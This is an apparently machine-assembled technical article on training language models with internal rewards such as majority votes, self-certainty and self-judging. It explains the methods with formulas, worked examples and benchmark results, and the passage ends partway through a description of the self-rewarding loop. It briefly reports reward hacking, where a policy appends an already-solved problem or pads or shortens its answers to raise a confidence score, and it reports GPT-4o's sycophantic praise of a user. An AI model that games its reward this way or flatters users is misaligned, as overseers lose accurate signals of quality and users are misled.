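# Self-consistent internal rewards in language models: training for alignment without external labels

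## What it means for a model to supply its own reward

Training a language model usually requires an external label for each output, such as a person's preference, an entry in an answer key, or the result of running a program. Some methods replace that label with an internal reward, a score computed only from the model. A developer can sample several answers to one question and reward the most common one, prompt the model to grade its own answers, or reward answers to which the model gave high probability. These scores all measure some kind of self-consistency, meaning agreement among the model's own outputs or scores. Much of the research concerns mathematics, where researchers can use an answer key to check afterwards whether the model improved. Alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people want, is harder because there is often no answer key.

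### Policies, base models and fine-tuning

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Sampling a token, appending it and repeating the step produces an answer. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

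In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model is a policy whose actions are answers. Training changes the model's weights, $\theta$, and so moves probability from some answers to others.

The first and largest stage, pretraining, adjusts the weights to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. This produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of prompting the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about governors and gambling law and with scraps of calendar pages. A model that has had further training, generally called fine-tuning, answers in two sentences and stops.

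The standard recipe for fine-tuning on human judgements, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), took its familiar form in OpenAI's InstructGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes. Developers first train the base model to imitate good answers. They then show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. Each such preference pair, with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, goes into training a reward model, a second network that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for an answer. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to the choices:

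$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards predict an even split between the two answers, and a gap of 2 predicts that people choose the better one about 88% of the time. In the last stage the policy learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, under a penalty for drifting from a reference model, normally the model as it stood after the first stage:

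$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers sampled from the policy. It grows when the policy puts probability on answers to which the reference model gave little. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by preventing the policy from settling on one high-scoring answer. Lambert reports that when developers lose control of optimisation, models repeat themselves, switch languages, or write mathematics that is easy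 to follow but badly wrong. The penalty limits how far a faulty reward can move the policy, but it does not correct the reward.

### Two ways to turn scores into training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best policy is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

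$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big)$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and computing it would mean summing over every possible answer. Solving the equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term cancels, leaving a loss that needs nothing but the two models' probabilities for the two answers:

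$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_\theta(y) = \beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The loss falls when the preferred answer has gained more probability than the rejected one, relative to the reference model. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair contributes a loss of $\log 2$. As training proceeds, the pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round get the largest updates. Only the relative gain counts, so the loss can fall while both answers become less likely, provided the rejected one loses more. $s_\theta(y)$ is the implicit reward, which later methods use on its own as a score.

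The DPO formula has no term for who marked $y_w$ as better. If the model itself picks the winner, the same code runs and the loss falls just as smoothly. A falling loss therefore shows that the policy has learned the preferences in the data, whether or not those preferences were good.

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), works with scores instead of pairs. Older reinforcement learning methods for language models trained an extra network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how good an answer to expect. GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question and lets the group's average play that part. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

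$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far in one update, and the drift penalty is added directly to the loss. In the original experiments, $G$ was 64 and the penalty's coefficient was 0.04.

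Suppose a developer samples eight answers and gives a reward of 1 to those that match the most common answer and 0 to the rest. Seven samples end in 12 and one ends in 15. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each of the seven gets an advantage of 0.38 and the other gets −2.65. If 15 is the right answer, training pushes hardest against the only correct sample. If all eight had agreed, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question, whether the shared answer was right or wrong.

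### Why developers want to do without labels

The most obvious reason to replace human labels is their cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs at least $1, and sometimes more than $10 per prompt, while a judgement from another AI model costs less than a cent. RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of preferences. At these prices, 50,000 would cost at least $50,000 from people and under $500 from a model. An internal reward costs only the computation. Labels also become outdated when the training goal changes, and one aim of *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) was to avoid collecting new ones each time.

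Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has low noise and high bias. More data averages out noise but not a bias that every label shares, and labels that a model produces for itself are likely to share one.

The other reason is that people may not be able to supply good labels at any price. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, expect reliable labels to become infeasible as models reach or pass human experts in specialised fields. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, illustrate the problem with a small experiment. Five annotators read pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and guessed which was the man's. They were right 60% of the time on test examples and 53.8% on the examples meant for training. A language model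 reached 80% with golden labels, the trusted labels of the benchmark. Training on the annotators' guesses would have wasted much of what the model could already do. The task is only a stand-in for the cases that motivate the research, because the bloggers had reported their gender. In those cases, nobody has known answers against which to measure the model's accuracy.

### Consistent, correct and wanted

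An internal reward measures whether an output is consistent with the model's other outputs or scores. Developers hope that it will also favour outputs that are correct (true or valid) and outputs that people want. The method can work because these properties often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

A model can be consistent and wrong, as when it repeats a widespread misconception. Rafailov and colleagues remark that a model should know about a false belief held by half the population but should not assert it in half of its answers. A reward for agreement cannot make that distinction, so a false belief that appears in most of the samples wins the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the popular wrong answer then earns the reward and its share of the vote grows over the next rounds. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for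 Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the correct answer to a hard reasoning problem is often not the most frequent one, and that the majority can reflect a systematic error.

The answer people prefer is also not always the correct one, and this was true of human labels well before anyone tried to remove them. After an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o praised a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet. Lambert connects such flattery, known as sycophancy, with preference data that gives too much weight to support and confidence. People can also reject a correct answer. Bai and colleagues use a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi as an example of what a model should decline, even though working instructions would be accurate.

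Wen and colleagues built a case in which consistency could not find what people wanted. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it, and asked a model to label the better poem in each pair. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels that support one another. It did no better than guessing, because the model's notion of a good poem did not include mentioning the sun.

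These distinctions determine what a benchmark result shows. A gain on mathematics problems is evidence about correctness but not much evidence about values. For helpfulness, the golden labels are themselves opinions. In the test set that Wen and colleagues used, the "correct" preference was the majority vote of four people.

### The outside information that remains

Almost every method called label-free uses some outside information. Some developers acknowledge this. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define "self" to mean that the improvement loop runs without ongoing human work, and they allow teacher models, verifiers and separate reward models inside it. Anyone judging a claim of self-improvement therefore has to check what outside information the method used before the loop began and, in some cases, while it ran.

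Human input is easiest to find in the demonstrations and examples of judging used for training. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to grade its own answers, starting with 3,200 human-written demonstrations of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade. A model wrote the gradings, but the researchers kept only those that ranked answers as humans had. A successor, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), reused this kind of judging data and started from a version of Llama 3 that its developer had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Constitutional AI used human labels for helpfulness but not for harm, and Bai and colleagues call the resulting preference model a hybrid of human and AI judgement.

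The choice of prompts also brings in outside information. The prompts for harmlessness training in Constitutional AI came partly from crowdworkers whose job was to bait a model into harmful replies, which showed the developers where the problems were. Yuan and colleagues used a fixed outside model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, to write new prompts. According to Wen and colleagues, that family of models had been trained using about 3 million human preference judgements. For rewards based on voting, someone must pick questions whose final answers a program can extract and compare. Mathematics has plenty of these, but many general tasks have no suitable rule for counting votes, according to He and colleagues.

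A few written instructions can convey much of what developers want from a model. The grading prompt of Yuan and colleagues awards up to five points, one of them for an answer that is well organised and clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, which reflects the developers' taste. Constitutional AI used about ten principles, which Bai and colleagues admit they chose in a fairly ad hoc way. Wen and colleagues used no human labels to train a reward model for a Claude assistant, but they did supply the statement to be judged: "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". They also wrote logical rules stating that two different answers to one mathematics problem cannot both be true, and that A cannot be better than B while B is better than A. Without some such rule, a model could score highly by giving every item the same label. Applying the rule also requires knowing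 which items in the dataset belong to the same question.

Outside information is easiest to overlook when it enters through the decision of when to stop training. Yuan and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and had Claude 2, another company's model, compare its answers on 253 validation examples with those of the previous copy. They used these comparisons to choose which copy to keep, though not to compute the loss. A developer who uses a labelled benchmark to pick a checkpoint or a learning rate also brings in outside information. When the benefits of a reward may not last through a long run, this can be the most valuable information in the whole procedure.

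Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that when a model improves without labels, the supervision is already in the pretrained model. The search for coherent answers is unsupervised, but the pipeline as a whole is semi-supervised. Their guarantee depends on how well the pretrained model approximates the process that produced the true answers. This seems right, since people wrote most of the text from which the model learned what "correct" and "harmless" mean, and an internal reward draws on that learning. The method reduces the need for labels, but it cannot supply a standard that was in neither the pretraining nor the instructions.

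### A short history

The idea is older than language models. He and colleagues trace it to two methods for training classifiers. Entropy minimisation (2004) trained a classifier to be confident on unlabelled data, and pseudo-labelling (2013) treated the classifier's own confident guesses as true labels. Constitutional AI introduced model-generated preferences into assistant training in December 2022. DPO made preference training much simpler the following year, and in January 2024 self-rewarding language models used one network to both answer and grade, over repeated rounds of training. Later label-free reinforcement learning methods dropped the grading prompt. *TTRL* (April 2025) trained on unlabelled test questions with the majority answer as the pseudo-label, and other groups soon rewarded the model's confidence directly. By March 2026 there were enough of these methods for He and colleagues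 to compare their failures. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), which pairs majority votes with DPO, observed that the field still lacked a formal account of when a model's own labels are reliable.

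## Scoring answers by their agreement with one another or by the model's confidence

Two families of internal reward need no grading prompt. Agreement rewards compare several answers to one question and favour those that match. Certainty rewards rise with the model's confidence, measured from its next-token probabilities, so they can score a single answer. The usual argument for agreement, given by Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, is that a model's mistakes are often random, so wrong solutions seldom arrive at the same answer several times. The argument for confidence is that models tend to be less confident on problems they cannot solve. Both arguments hold on average, but a training loop applies the rewards to every question, including those where the arguments fail.

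### The majority-vote reward in TTRL

For each unlabelled test question, the loop in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, runs as follows:

1. The model writes 64 solutions, with some randomness in the sampling so that they differ.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution, normally a number or a short expression.
3. The program counts the extracted answers and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label.
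4. Solutions that match the pseudo-label earn 1, and the others earn 0.
5. GRPO updates the model on 32 of the 64 solutions.
6. When the question comes round again, the updated model votes afresh.

The answer with the most votes wins, even without a majority. Repeating the vote as the model improves matters because a better model can produce better pseudo-labels. On AMC, a set of American competition problems, the average score of single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after training was more than 20 points higher than the untrained model's score with voting.

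The main results compare each model before and after training. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, AIME 2024 is a harder mathematics competition, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
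| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

These are large gains, although an untrained base model is a weak baseline. In a more demanding comparison on MATH-500, TTRL's learning curve was close to that of reinforcement learning on the same test questions with their true answers. The gains also depended on what the model could already do. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained on each difficulty level of MATH-500 separately, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and by 17 on the hardest. Accuracy improved least on GPQA, possibly because multiple-choice questions have few options, so wrong answers are more likely to coincide and can easily outvote the right one.

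### Eight samples with a wrong majority

Suppose the right answer to a question is 15, and eight samples end in 12, 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 9 and 7. The vote picks 12, so the four samples that end in 12 earn a reward of 1 and the other four earn 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. The table compares the resulting GRPO advantages with those that an answer key would have produced.

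| Final answer | Samples | Majority-vote reward | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 1 | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| 15 | 2 | 0 | −1.00 | +1.73 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.58 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.58 |

The update makes the four solutions that share a wrong answer more likely, and it penalizes the two correct solutions as much as the two stray errors. *Co-RL* (2026) analyzes the effect of many such updates in a simplified model of GRPO without clipping or a drift penalty. In that model, the share of correct answers falls to zero if it starts below one half and rises to one if it starts above. This threshold fits cases with two competing answers. When the wrong answers are scattered, the correct answer can be the most common with a much smaller share.

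*Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing happening with a real model. The problem was to find the whole number from 0 to 17 that leaves the same remainder as −11213141 when divided by 18. The answer 4 won the vote, so the correct answer, 13, received no reward.

TTRL can work on hard questions because many of its rewards are correct even when the vote is wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's vote found the right answer to only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. *TTRL* attributes this gap to a "lucky hit". When the vote picks a wrong answer, the only mistaken rewards are the 1s for that answer and the 0s for the right one. Every other wrong answer gets a 0, as it would with an answer key. The untrained model's wrong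 answers were widely scattered, and its most common answer made up only 16.6% of its samples. In the eight-sample example, the errors are concentrated, so reward accuracy is only 25%.

An update can be bad even when most of the rewards are correct, because GRPO gives large advantages to answers that win the vote with few samples. If a wrong answer wins with one sixth of the votes and no sample has the right answer, five sixths of the rewards are correct. But each winning sample gets an advantage of about +2.24, against −0.45 for each of the others, so the only answer the update reinforces is wrong.

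### Other ways to measure agreement

The 0-or-1 reward discards most of the information in the samples. Votes of 4–2–1–1 and 4–1–1–1–1 produce identical rewards, though only the first has a clear runner-up. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proves that reducing the votes to this reward cannot add information about correctness and can lose some.

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), which keeps the vote counts by grouping answers that mean the same thing and rewarding each answer with its group's share of the samples. Two answers mean the same thing if each implies the other. Pattern-matching rules check this for mathematics, and a small language model can check it for answers in words. In the example, the rewards are 0.5 for each 12, 0.25 for each 15 and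 0.125 for the 9 and the 7, which gives advantages of +0.96, −0.58 and −1.35. Training therefore discourages the correct answer, 15, though less than it discourages 9 and 7. The average reward over the samples is the sum of the squared shares, so it rises whenever samples move from a small group to a large one.

EMPO also skips questions on which the samples agree almost completely or hardly at all. It measures agreement by the entropy of the group shares, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$. The example has an entropy of 1.21, between 0 for full agreement and 2.08 for eight different answers, so the filter would probably keep it. Training with EMPO on 20,000 unlabelled problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 30.7% to 48.1% on a set of mathematics benchmarks. Training with EMPO on general reasoning questions raised Qwen2.5-7B from 32.1% to 50.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects.

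Co-Reward, introduced in *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), uses two wordings of each question, the original and a rephrasing by another model, Qwen3-32B. The policy answers each version eight times, and the majority answer to each version becomes the pseudo-label for the other. In the example, if most samples for the rephrased question ended in 15, the two 15s would get +1.73, as in the answer-key column. The method doesn't help if the model also makes the mistake that leads to 12 when it answers the rephrased question.

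Qwen3-8B-Base scored 93.7% with this swap on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and 89.8% with ordinary voting. It scored 93.5% with ordinary voting on both wordings and no swap, so most of the gain came from the extra rephrased questions. The swap added more on MATH500, where the model scored 81.2% with it and 80.2% without it. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the swap added 2.2 points on MATH500. A second version of the method takes the votes from a slowly updated copy of the policy and needs no rephrasing.

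CoVo compares the steps that lead to the answer. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a program splits each solution into steps, for instance at line breaks. After every step it computes how probable each candidate answer would be if the model had to answer at once. The solution's consistency, $\mathrm{Con}$, is the share of steps at which its own final answer leads. Its volatility, $\mathrm{Vol}$, marks the last step at which another candidate led, as a fraction of the solution's length. On questions from MATH and MMLU, correct solutions tended to settle early on their own answer, while incorrect ones wavered for longer. All $n$ solutions that share a final answer get the same reward:

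$$r = \frac{1}{n}\,\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Con}_i\,\big(\cos \mathrm{Vol}_i,\ \sin \mathrm{Vol}_i\big)\Big\|$$

A bonus for less predictable steps, meant to keep the samples varied, comes on top.

This reward is averaged over the solutions that share an answer, so an answer given by two samples can score higher than one given by four. Suppose the 15s in the example had a consistency of 0.8, the 12s 0.5 and the others 0.4. With equal volatility and no bonus, GRPO's normalisation would give each 15 an advantage of +1.67 and each 12 an advantage of −0.33. This is the only reward here that could reinforce the correct minority answer from a single set of samples, provided the correct solutions are steadier.

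Volatility has little effect on the reward. The length of a vector does not depend on its direction, so only differences in volatility among solutions with the same answer affect it. If every solution ending in 12 wavered until the last step, volatility would not lower the reward at all. Because the angles span at most one radian, differences in volatility can bring the reward at most 12% below the average consistency.

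Zhang, Yao and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models, Llama3.2-3B and Qwen2.5 at 3B and 7B, on questions from the Open-Reasoner-Zero dataset. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B scored 63.6% before training and 68.2% after CoVo, compared with 67.8% after TTRL, 67.4% after EMPO and 67.4% after GRPO with true answers. Llama3.2-3B rose from 47.0% to 51.2% with CoVo, compared with 51.0% for TTRL and 51.8% for GRPO with true answers. CoVo clearly improves on the starting models, but its 0.4-point lead over TTRL on Qwen2.5-3B amounts to two questions out of 500, so these results give little reason to prefer it to TTRL's plain vote.

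Votes can also produce preference pairs for DPO, as in self-consistency preference optimisation, which is older than TTRL. Prasad and colleagues sample $k$ solutions, take one with the most-voted answer as $y^+$ and one with the least-voted answer as $y^-$, and drop the question if the winner has too few votes. With $s_\theta$ as the implicit reward from DPO, the loss for each pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,w\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y^+) - s_\theta(y^-)\big) + \tfrac{\alpha}{|y^+|}\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\Big], \qquad w = \frac{\text{votes}(y^+)-\text{votes}(y^-)}{k}$$

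The weight $w$ gives lopsided votes more influence. The second term counters DPO's tendency to let both answers become less likely. The eight-sample example just meets the first-round threshold of half the votes, and it yields a pair with 12 as the chosen answer, 9 or 7 as the rejected answer, and a weight of 0.375. Unlike GRPO, training on this pair does not push directly against the correct answer, 15, because the pair doesn't include it, but it still strengthens the wrong answer, 12.

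Two rounds of training raised the base version of Llama-3 8B from 41.2% to 63.9% on GSM8K. Training on pairs built from true answers gave 64.3%, plain fine-tuning on majority answers gave 56.7%, and training on pairs ranked by an outside reward model gave 50.1%. Coming within 0.4 points of training with true answers is impressive, but Prasad and colleagues used labelled development questions to choose both the vote threshold and the checkpoint.

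Some researchers try to protect minority answers through the reward. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) gives a positive label only when agreement is strong, and otherwise relies on marking some answers as wrong. Huang and colleagues add a bonus for rare answers that grows as agreement weakens. An exponent in their formula controls how much weight the leading answer gets. With an exponent of 1, the rewards in the example are 0.85 for the 9 and the 7, 0.77 for the 15s and 0.65 for the 12s. With an exponent of 2, the 15s get the lowest reward. A bonus for rarity encourages variety, but it cannot distinguish a rare correct answer from a rare mistake.

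### Rewards for confidence

A certainty reward scores an answer using the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, without comparing it to other samples. The most direct version is the probability of the whole answer, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. This favours short answers, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. A 20-token answer with a probability of 0.8 per token scores over 400 times as high as a 100-token answer with 0.9 per token, although the model is more confident in each token of the longer answer.

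Taking the average log-probability per token removes that penalty, and He and colleagues suggest it as a likely remedy. But a model can raise its average by adding text that is easy to predict. For example, 50 tokens with probability 0.9 followed by 50 tokens of padding with probability 0.99 score better than the first 50 alone. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, tested both forms with GRPO. Rewarding the log-probability of the whole answer soon led Qwen2.5-3B to produce very short answers, and rewarding the average led Qwen2.5-1.5B to produce overlong ones. Accuracy fell in both cases.

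Token entropy looks at the whole next-token distribution instead of the chosen token:

$$r(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t})\big), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

The reward is highest where the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token, which happens both when it has high confidence in a calculation and when it is repeating text.

Self-certainty, the reward in Zhao and colleagues' method Intuitor, measures how far each next-token distribution is from $U$, the uniform distribution over the vocabulary $V$:

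$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t})\big) = -\frac{1}{|y|\,|V|}\sum_t\sum_{j\in V}\log\big(|V|\;\pi_\theta(j \mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

The inner sum counts every token in the vocabulary equally, so the many improbable ones dominate it. In effect, self-certainty measures how little probability the model gives to improbable tokens, which can differ from how much it gives to its top choice. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a model that gives them probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has a self-certainty of 2.08. One that gives 0.5, 0.4999, 0.00005 and 0.00005 scores 3.91, even though its top two tokens are almost equally likely. Judged by entropy, the first model is more confident. Self-certainty may therefore penalize a model less for splitting its probability between two reasonable steps.

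Intuitor replaces the correctness reward in GRPO with self-certainty. The current policy scores the answers. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy instead, the policy learned within about 100 updates to raise its score by appending a second problem that it had already solved. The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 problems of MATH, with seven samples per problem. The two code tests are LiveCodeBench, where the model writes programs, and CRUXEval, where it predicts a program's output.

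| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

The mathematics scores are two to three points lower than with either kind of answer label, though Zhao and colleagues describe them as matching GRPO. The striking result is an advantage on code, which was not in the training data, but this advantage is fragile. Without the drift penalty, the LiveCodeBench score was 8.1%, below the base model's. With Qwen2.5-7B, the advantage on that test disappeared, as self-certainty reached 19.0% and true answers 20.0%. The fully open model OLMo-2 showed no advantage on either code test. Qwen2.5-14B, however, did slightly better with self-certainty than with true answers on all four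 tests.

Comparisons by other groups give a less favourable picture of confidence. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained several models with each reward in one set-up and reported these scores on MATH500:

| Model and training questions | Before | Self-certainty | Token entropy | Majority vote | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH | 72.4 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 79.8 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | 71.2 | 71.6 | 77.0 | 77.4 | 78.6 |
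| Qwen3-4B-Base, DAPO-14k | 71.2 | 68.4 | 76.6 | 73.4 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 39.2 | 43.4 | 43.4 | 46.8 | 47.0 |

Self-certainty gave the least dependable results in the table, and in one row it left the model worse than before. Some of the variation arises because runs began to collapse at different times. Huang and colleagues found a clearer ranking with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. Training with true answers raised the model's score from 33.2% to 38.3%, compared with 38.1% for TTRL, 35.7% for entropy and 34.8% for Intuitor. Plain majority voting is the sensible default for problems with short, checkable answers.

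### Choosing a reward

Comparing final answers requires care even in mathematics, because a program that treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different will split the vote. Outputs with more structure need a standard form. *RobustFlow* (2025), which trains models to write workflows for AI agents, converts each workflow into a graph of its steps and counts identical graphs as votes for the same plan. If there is no standard form, the developer has to rely on another model to group answers by meaning, and that model's mistakes cause errors in the reward.

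Voting also takes more samples, and extra samples fix only one kind of error. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates errors caused by a small sample from errors caused by the model favouring a wrong answer overall. If the model in the example tends to say 15 more often than 12, a vote over 64 samples will probably pick 15. But if it says 12 half the time, 64 samples will only confirm the mistake, and in general nobody can detect that bias without outside labels.

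Certainty rewards don't require a vote, but GRPO still needs a group of answers to compare, so they save less computation than they seem to. Increasing Intuitor's samples from seven to fourteen raised its MATH500 score from 61.2% to 64.4%. CoVo adds more computation, requiring 320 extra probability calculations for a single question with eight ten-step solutions and four candidate answers.

Length matters much more for certainty rewards than for votes. A vote depends only on the final answer, so it neither rewards padding nor penalizes a long derivation, whereas every token affects a certainty reward. When Zhao and colleagues moved to larger models, their original recipe failed at once because Qwen2.5-7B would solve the problem and then start on an unrelated one. They had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and take sixteen samples per problem.

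For open-ended text, even clustering by meaning helps only when good answers mean much the same thing. Eight good poems on different subjects form eight clusters, so each poem gets the same reward of 1/8 and every advantage is zero. EMPO's results on general questions do not cover this kind of text, because Zhang, Wu and colleagues removed questions with long reference answers and tested the model on multiple-choice benchmarks.

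Certainty rewards can be applied to any text, but there is little evidence that they improve it. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4.1 compares replies to everyday requests, Intuitor raised Qwen2.5-3B's win rate from 3.7% to 7.1%. GRPO with true mathematics answers raised it to 6.9%, so most of the gain may come from learning to answer in a chat format. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct already had that skill, and training on mathematics weakened it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that its score on IFEval, which checks whether replies follow explicit instructions, fell from 57.3% to 54.9% with self-certainty, 48.0% with majority voting and 47.5% with true answers.

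## Scoring answers with the model as judge or with its own probabilities

Voting needs final answers that a program can compare, so it cannot rank two summaries or two letters of advice. Two other internal rewards, judge rewards and implicit rewards, can rank them. For a judge reward, the developer prompts the model to evaluate an answer. An implicit reward measures how much more probable an answer is under the trained model than under a reference model, so it needs no evaluation prompt.

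### Asking for a score or a comparison

The simplest judge prompt contains a request, one answer, a rubric, and an instruction to write a short justification followed by a score. Sampled scores vary, so developers usually average several. The wording of the rubric can greatly affect how often the scores agree with human rankings. Yuan and colleagues tried two five-point scales on the same model. One added up points for separate merits, such as relevance and clarity, and its scores ordered pairs of answers as people did 65.1% of the time. The other described five levels of quality, and its scores agreed with people only 26.6% of the time. This is far below the 50% expected from random ordering, probably because the second prompt often gave both answers the same score.

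A judge can also compare two answers directly. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, put both answers into the prompt and ask for one token that names the better one. Instead of sampling this verdict, they read its probability:

$$P_{\text{judge}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \pi_\theta(v_1 \mid \text{judge prompt}, x, y_1, y_2)$$

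Here $v_1$ is the token that names $y_1$. The calculation takes one pass through the model, without generating text, and gives both the direction and the strength of the preference. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) test a version for single answers. They ask the model whether the answer is correct and use the probability of "Yes" as the score.

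The model's verdicts depend on the order of the answers and the wording of the prompt, so Zhou and colleagues average over two wordings and both orders. Suppose that with the first wording, the model gives $y_1$ a probability of 0.90 of being preferred when it comes first and 0.50 when it comes second, and that with the second wording, it gives 0.75 and 0.35. The average is 0.625, so $y_1$ is preferred, although the model would have picked $y_2$ from the last prompt alone. Swapping the order cancels a constant preference for one position, but averaging does not remove errors common to all four prompts, including any bias towards the model's own style. Zhou and colleagues also subtract a penalty for length, because reward models tend to favour long answers.

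### The self-rewarding loop

In January 2024, Yuan and colleagues used Llama 2 70B as both writer and judge. Their first round was ordinary fine-tuning on the seed data, the human-written answers and the grading examples. Each later round ran as follows:

1. A fixed outside model wrote new prompts after seeing eight examples, six from the seed data and two that a model had generated.
2. The current model wrote four answers to each prompt.
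3. The same model scored each answer three times against the rubric, and a program averaged the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair, unless their scores were equal.
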